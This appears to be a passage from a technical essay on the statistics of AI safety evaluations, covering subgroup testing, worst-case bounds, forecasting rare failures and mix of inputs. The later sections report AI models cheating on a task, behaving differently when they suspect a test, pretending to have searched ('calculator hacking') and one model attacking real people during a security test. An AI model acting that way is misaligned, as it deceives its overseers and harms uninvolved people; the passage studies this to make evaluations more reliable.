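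The drawback is a stricter standard of evidence. With 20 patterns, α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, ten patterns can be accepted only if each has a p-value of at most 0.0006, compared with 0.05 for Benjamini–Hochberg. Madras and colleagues used a somewhat less strict version, which brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target but found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Their own algorithm, DISCO, recovers some of the lost patterns by setting M to the number of patterns tested instead of a limit fixed in advance.

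#### Small groups and unstable clusters

Small groups give unreliable results even without a search. With 20 prompts and a safe rate of 80%, the 95% interval extends about 18 points in each direction. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) suggests training a generative model on the whole test set and using it to create more examples of small groups. In experiments that mainly used tables of personal data, this method estimated performance on minority groups more accurately than the real test data alone. It works only if the generator has learned the group correctly, so writing more prompts is usually safer when testing a language model.

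Clusters need a further check, because clustering algorithms can divide data that have no natural groups. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped 1,253 difficult tasks by which of 18 models failed on them. Its clusters were better separated than those in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, which is strong evidence that the failures have some structure, but not that each cluster is real. A repeat run produced 23 clusters instead of 25, and one cluster contained 278 tasks. An evaluator should rerun the algorithm with different random seeds and on different halves of the inputs, and keep only the groups that reappear.

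### A procedure for evaluators

1. Before running the test, list the groups that might respond differently and the smallest difference that would matter. Calculate how many prompts an interaction test needs to detect it.
2. Set aside a random part of the prompts, large enough to detect that difference, and do not look at their results yet.
3. Run both versions of the model on the same prompts and sample each prompt several times. If the change is an edit to the prompt, also run paraphrases that change a similar share of the text.
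4. Split the answers to each prompt into two halves and calculate the covariance of the effects across prompts. If it is no larger than in shuffled data, collect more answers before searching for unknown groups.
5. Report the effect in each group on the list, and test the interactions with a correction for the number of tests.
6. Search the prompts that were not set aside for other groups. Use a regression tree if there are measured features, and slice discovery if there are none.
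7. Write down a definition of each group found, then test it on the prompts that were set aside, again with a correction for multiple tests.
8. For any group that passes, write new prompts that fit its definition and measure the effect on those.
9. Publish the number of groups examined and the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected, including when it found nothing.

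## When a safety claim based on an average is valid

An evaluator may search for hidden subpopulations and find none, or may have no budget to search. The average can still support some claims about safety. Suppose a developer changes a model, the average failure rate in tests falls, and the developer concludes that the change will reduce harm in use. This follows if three conditions hold:

- The claim is about expected harm, meaning the total over all uses, and not about a particular user or group.
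- The harms from separate failures add up.
- The mix of inputs in use matches the mix in the test, or the evaluator has reweighted the test results to match it.

If the change moves every input in the same direction, the conclusion holds for any mix.

### Expected harm

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compare several OpenAI models on real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.2 gave disallowed answers about violent wrongdoing in 24.9 of every 100,000 responses, and GPT-5.4 in 15.9. These averages are the right evidence for a claim that the newer model produces fewer such answers in total. They would not support a claim that GPT-5.4 is safer for teenagers, because the rate for teenagers could have risen while the overall rate fell.

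Some safety claims are about whether a failure will happen at all. If the failure probabilities on n inputs are p₁ to pₙ and the failures are independent, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 10 million conversations has a one in 10 million probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. When all the probabilities are small, this chance depends almost entirely on their sum, so the average is enough to calculate it. How the risk is spread matters more when some probabilities are large. If 100 inputs have an average failure probability of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 63% when they all carry equal risk, but 100% when one input always fails and the others never do. For catastrophic failures, the bigger practical problem is measuring an average as small as one in 10 million.

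### Harms that add up

If a shop's chatbot quotes wrong prices and the shop refunds each affected customer, the total cost is the sum of the refunds. The average cost per conversation, multiplied by the number of conversations, gives that total. Failures can differ in severity, as long as the evaluator weights each one by its cost.

Harms are not additive when one failure is dangerous only in combination with another. For example, an attacker may need a model's help with two steps of a plan. The average rate of help is 50% whether the model helps with each step half of the time, or with one step 90% of the time and the other 10%. If help with one step is independent of help with the other, the plan succeeds 25% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

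Failures can also do more damage when they happen together. Suppose an AI agent sends 0.1% of a company's payments to the wrong account. Staff may be able to recover a few wrong payments a day, but not a year's worth that all go out in one afternoon after a supplier changes its invoice format. Copies of one model are prone to such clusters of failures because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

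### The mix in use

To reweight a test result, an evaluator multiplies the failure rate in each subpopulation by its share of real use, instead of its share of the test, and adds up the results. Suppose a test set is half ordinary and half adversarial prompts, and a model fails on 0.2% of the ordinary ones and 8% of the adversarial ones. The test average is 4.1%. If only 1% of real requests are adversarial, the expected failure rate in use is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 8% ≈ 0.28%. Reweighting only works for subpopulations that the test includes, so it can't estimate the failure rate on prompts with images if the test has none.

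Williams and colleagues avoided reweighting by taking their test inputs from real use. They sampled de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. They made 60 forecasts of how often a model would misbehave in a particular way, and the correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

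One of OpenAI's older tests does not meet the condition because it consists of real prompts that previously led models to misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% in this test but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in real traffic. The simulation had correctly forecast a fall. In 13 comparisons where the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 12 times and the older test seven times.

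Matching the mix did not make every forecast accurate. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers also regenerated responses in GPT-5.4's own conversations, which guaranteed the right mix. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which led the model to treat the same inputs differently. Matching the mix is enough only if a model treats an input the same way in a test as in use.

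The mix of inputs in use also changes over time. The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Tasks can become longer too. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and based new tests on those incidents. It argued that a test should reflect both the distribution and the length of real tasks.

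Attackers deliberately change the mix of prompts. If a model fails on only one of 100 known attack prompts, its average failure rate is 1%. Once people share the prompt that works, the failure rate among attackers could approach 100%.

### Changes that move every input the same way

Some changes cannot increase the rate of harmful responses on any input. For example, an output filter that blocks certain responses and passes the rest unaltered can only lower that rate or leave it the same. The average rate therefore falls or stays the same for any mix of inputs, and the mix affects only the size of the improvement. This is a valid safety claim even if total harm is not the sum of the harms from individual responses, provided that fewer failures never mean more harm.

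This argument fails if users react to a blocked response by rephrasing their request until something worse gets through, because the filter then changes the inputs. It also applies only to harm. The filter will block some useful responses, so on every input it either reduces helpfulness or leaves it unchanged.

Retraining rarely meets this condition. For example, when researchers retrained a reward model to stop favouring long responses, it became more accurate on some safety prompts and less accurate on others. An evaluator cannot establish the condition by testing alone, because an untested input could always be an exception, so the best evidence is usually the design of the change.

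### How badly a subpopulation can do

Someone who knows only the average can still limit how bad the results in a subpopulation could be. Let p be the failure rate over all inputs, q the rate in a subpopulation with share w, and r the rate on all other inputs. Then

p = wq + (1 − w)r

Since r cannot be negative, wq is at most p, and therefore

q ≤ p/w

A model that fails on 1% of inputs overall could still fail on up to 20% of a subpopulation that makes up 5% of the inputs, or on all of a subpopulation that makes up 1%. The overall rate also limits how large a bad subpopulation can be. If the overall failure rate is p, a subpopulation with failure rate q can make up at most p/q of the inputs. With an overall rate of 1%, a subpopulation on which the model fails at least half the time can make up at most 2% of the inputs.

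With the claude.ai system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of Anthropic's harmful requests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. If each of the 112 combinations of area and language had an equal share of the requests, the failure rate could be at most 7.5% in any one area, 3.3% in any one language, and 53% in any one combination. Anthropic could calculate the actual rates, but a reader who has only the average cannot rule out rates this high.

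### No failures in 3,000 tests

A test that finds no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model passes all 3,000 tests, its average failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

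By the bound p/w, this guarantees little about a small subpopulation. A subpopulation that makes up 1% of inputs could still have a failure rate of 0.1%/0.01 = 10%, and the model could fail every time on one that makes up 0.1%. The 10% figure is not an artefact of a loose bound, because about 30 of the 3,000 tests would come from the 1% subpopulation, and applying the rule of three to them directly also gives 3/30 = 10%.

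An evaluator who knows which subpopulation is risky can set a much tighter limit on its failure rate by testing it more heavily. Suppose 1,500 tests come from the risky 1% of inputs and 1,500 from the rest, and none fails. If the failure rate is q in the risky subpopulation and r elsewhere, the chance of this result is about e^(−1500q − 1500r), which is at least 5% only if q + r is no more than 0.2%. Compared with 3,000 tests drawn from the ordinary mix, the limit for the risky subpopulation falls from 10% to 0.2%, while the limit for the overall rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Williams and colleagues suggest using similar stratified sampling, and correcting for the distorted mix, to estimate rare failures in future simulations.

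The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and the grading is perfect. Sampling ten answers to each of 300 prompts gives 3,000 answers, and the limit is 0.1% if those answers are independent. If failures come from a few prompts on which the model always fails, only the 300 prompts count and the limit is 1%. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the 0.1% limit to 0.2%.

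Williams and colleagues made a more cautious version of this calculation for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 turns of real traffic. They assumed that their automated audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The audit found none. On those assumptions, any new kind of misbehaviour had a rate below 0.003%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%, but a kind of misbehaviour must produce about 20 cases on average before it is almost certain to produce ten. A rate just below 0.003% would still mean nearly 30,000 cases in a billion turns. The assumption about the audit is also hard to check. Its main support is that the audit, applied retrospectively, would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

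### The worst share of the inputs

The bound p/w is the worst result consistent with the average. An evaluator with data on individual inputs can estimate how bad the worst subpopulation is. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, make this estimate without naming the groups in advance. The evaluator chooses a minimum share α and attributes Z, such as language, topic and prompt length. Let μ(Z) be the average loss for inputs with attributes Z, where the loss could be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The worst-case subpopulation performance W(α) is the highest average of μ(Z) in any subpopulation that makes up at least α of the inputs.

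Finding it does not require searching through every possible group. The worst subpopulation consists of the inputs with the highest values of μ(Z), so W(α) is the average of μ(Z) over the worst α share. Suppose a model fails on 1% of simple requests, which make up 80% of the inputs, on 5% of technical requests (15% of inputs) and on 20% of medical requests (5% of inputs). Its overall failure rate is 2.55%. The worst tenth of the inputs consists of all the medical requests and an equal number of technical ones, so

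W(10%) = (5 × 20% + 5 × 5%)/10 = 12.5%

| Minimum share α | Worst-case failure rate W(α) | Limit from the average alone, p/α |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 51% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | 8.75% | 12.75% |
| 100% | 2.55% | 2.55% |

If the evaluator can't decide on α, Li and colleagues suggest choosing the highest acceptable loss instead. They define the certificate α* as the smallest share for which W(α) is acceptable. With a limit of 10%, α* in this example is 15%, since (5 × 20% + 10 × 5%)/15 = 10%. Every subpopulation definable by Z that makes up at least 15% of the inputs therefore has an average failure rate of at most 10%. A smaller α* is better because the guarantee covers smaller groups.

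The same number also limits the average failure rate under some changes in the mix of inputs. Because the definition allows a subpopulation to include only part of a group, the limit holds for any new mix in which no kind of input becomes more than 1/α times as common as before. In the example, the average failure rate stays at or below 12.5% as long as no kind of request becomes more than ten times as common.

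The guarantee covers only groups that the chosen attributes can define. If simple, technical and medical requests were equally common in every language, and the evaluator used language as the only attribute, μ(Z) would be 2.55% for every language and W(α) would be 2.55% for every α, so the medical requests would stay hidden. Combinations of attributes can also matter. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin has errors that vary much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either one.

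Adding every available attribute to Z is not a solution, because nobody observes μ(Z) directly and each test gives only one loss. If Z identified every individual prompt and the evaluator had one answer to each, the worst 2.55% of inputs would be the failures, with a failure rate of 100%. Li and colleagues therefore use one part of the data to train a model that predicts the loss from Z, and the other part to calculate the average over the worst inputs, with a correction for errors in the predictions. This takes more data when the attributes are more complicated.

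### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Developers also want to know about failures too rare to appear in any test they can feasibly run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of such failures from the highest-risk test queries instead of the average over all of them. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only safe responses may still have an elicitation probability of 0.01%.

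Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries n increases. If p(n) is the probability that one query in n exceeds, then −ln(−ln p(n)) rises roughly in a straight line with ln n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p(n) by about the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.01%. Then −ln p falls from 11.5 to 9.2, a factor of 0.8. If the pattern continues, it falls to 7.4 for one query in 10,000 and 5.9 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.06% and 0.28%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

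In the researchers' main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

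The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, because the main experiment measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key ingredient. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half of the time.

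Like an average, the forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts against attackers who adapt. The method could also fail if a small group of queries causes failures for a separate reason. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, and the other queries provide no information about the phrase.

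### When a model suspects a test

Even if a test matches real use in topic, language and difficulty, the model may be able to detect that it is a test. If this affects its behaviour, the runs in which it suspects a test form a subpopulation. Their share may be much smaller in real use, which changes the mix. If the model suspects a test in every test run, the test average contains no information about how often it fails when it doesn't suspect one.

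In an extreme case found by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The remaining 4% of runs are too few to show much about how the model behaves when it doesn't consider this. If the overall failure rate p in such a test were 1%, the failure rate in those runs, which make up a share w = 0.04 of the total, could be as high as p/w = 1%/0.04 = 25%.

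The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. The model may have considered that it was being tested without believing it, and it may have suspected a test in some of the other runs without writing it down. The figure also does not show how often the model has the same thought in real use. If the thought were just as common in real use, the mix would be the same and the test average would be no less valid.

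Other evidence suggests that real use differs greatly from standard tests in this respect. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from the simulated deployment. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 discussed how others might be overseeing or grading it in 62% of cases in tests for scheming, compared with 0.12% in real use. Basing tests on real conversations therefore seems to remove most of this difference.

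#### The effect on behaviour

A more direct way to measure the effect of suspicion is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. The task was an obvious trap even without the added line, so 34% may not be the rate for an unsuspecting model.

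Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction when they studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they tested behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured had a large effect, and telling them the wrong objective had a large effect in the opposite direction. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that suspicion always makes a model look safer. A test average may also combine runs in which the model guessed the objective correctly with runs in which it guessed wrong, and the two effects can cancel.

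Counting how often a model suspects a test does not settle the question either. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this criticism of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's interpretability tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the card provides little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. (The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so they do not conflict.)

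Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model suspects it is being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. A low failure rate is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

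### When the average is the better guide

Reporting every subpopulation separately can also mislead, because a gap between two groups can come from the data and not from the way the model treats them. Suppose a model fails on 2% of easy prompts and 12% of hard ones in every language. If 20% of the English prompts and 60% of the Hindi prompts are hard, its failure rate is 4% in English and 8% in Hindi. The model does equally well in both languages on prompts of the same difficulty, so retraining it on Hindi might be the wrong response. The 8% would still be the right figure for expected harm if real Hindi requests have the same mix of easy and hard prompts.

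Hospital data show the same effect. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained models to predict which patients would die in hospital. With few exceptions, the groups with higher death rates also had higher losses. Much of this is to be expected from the way they measured loss. If a model knows only a group's death rate d and predicts that for everyone, its average log loss is

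−d × ln(d) − (1 − d) × ln(1 − d)

This is 0.04 at the 0.6% death rate of patients aged 30 to 45 and 0.17 at the 4.1% rate of those aged 75 to 90. The second figure is more than four times the first, although the model has equally good information about both groups. Differences in death rates do not explain every gap. The AUC, which does not depend directly on the death rate, was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men.

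Estimates for subpopulations are also noisier, and the worst of many noisy estimates is especially misleading. Suppose a model is safe on 95% of prompts in each of 40 topics, and a test has 50 prompts per topic. The average over all 2,000 prompts is accurate to within about 1 point. The worst topic will typically have about six failures, so the model will appear to be safe on only 88% of prompts in that topic.

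The overall average can be a better estimate for a subpopulation than the subpopulation's own result. In this example, sampling alone gives each topic's measured rate a standard error of 3.1 points. If the topics' true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, the overall average would typically be off by only about 2 points for each topic. A weighted average of the overall average and the topic's measured rate would be more accurate still, with a weight of 2²/(2² + 3.1²), or about 0.3, on the measured rate. A topic with a measured rate of 88% would then have an estimated rate of about 93%.

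Changes to training do not always fix a real gap either. Pfohl and colleagues tried training a separate model for each group, balancing the groups in the training data, and optimising directly for the worst-off group. They tested these methods on five prediction tasks from three sets of hospital records. With few exceptions, none did better for any group than ordinary training on all patients together, which minimises the average loss. They conclude that doing better for a particular group may require more data from its patients, or less noisy data.
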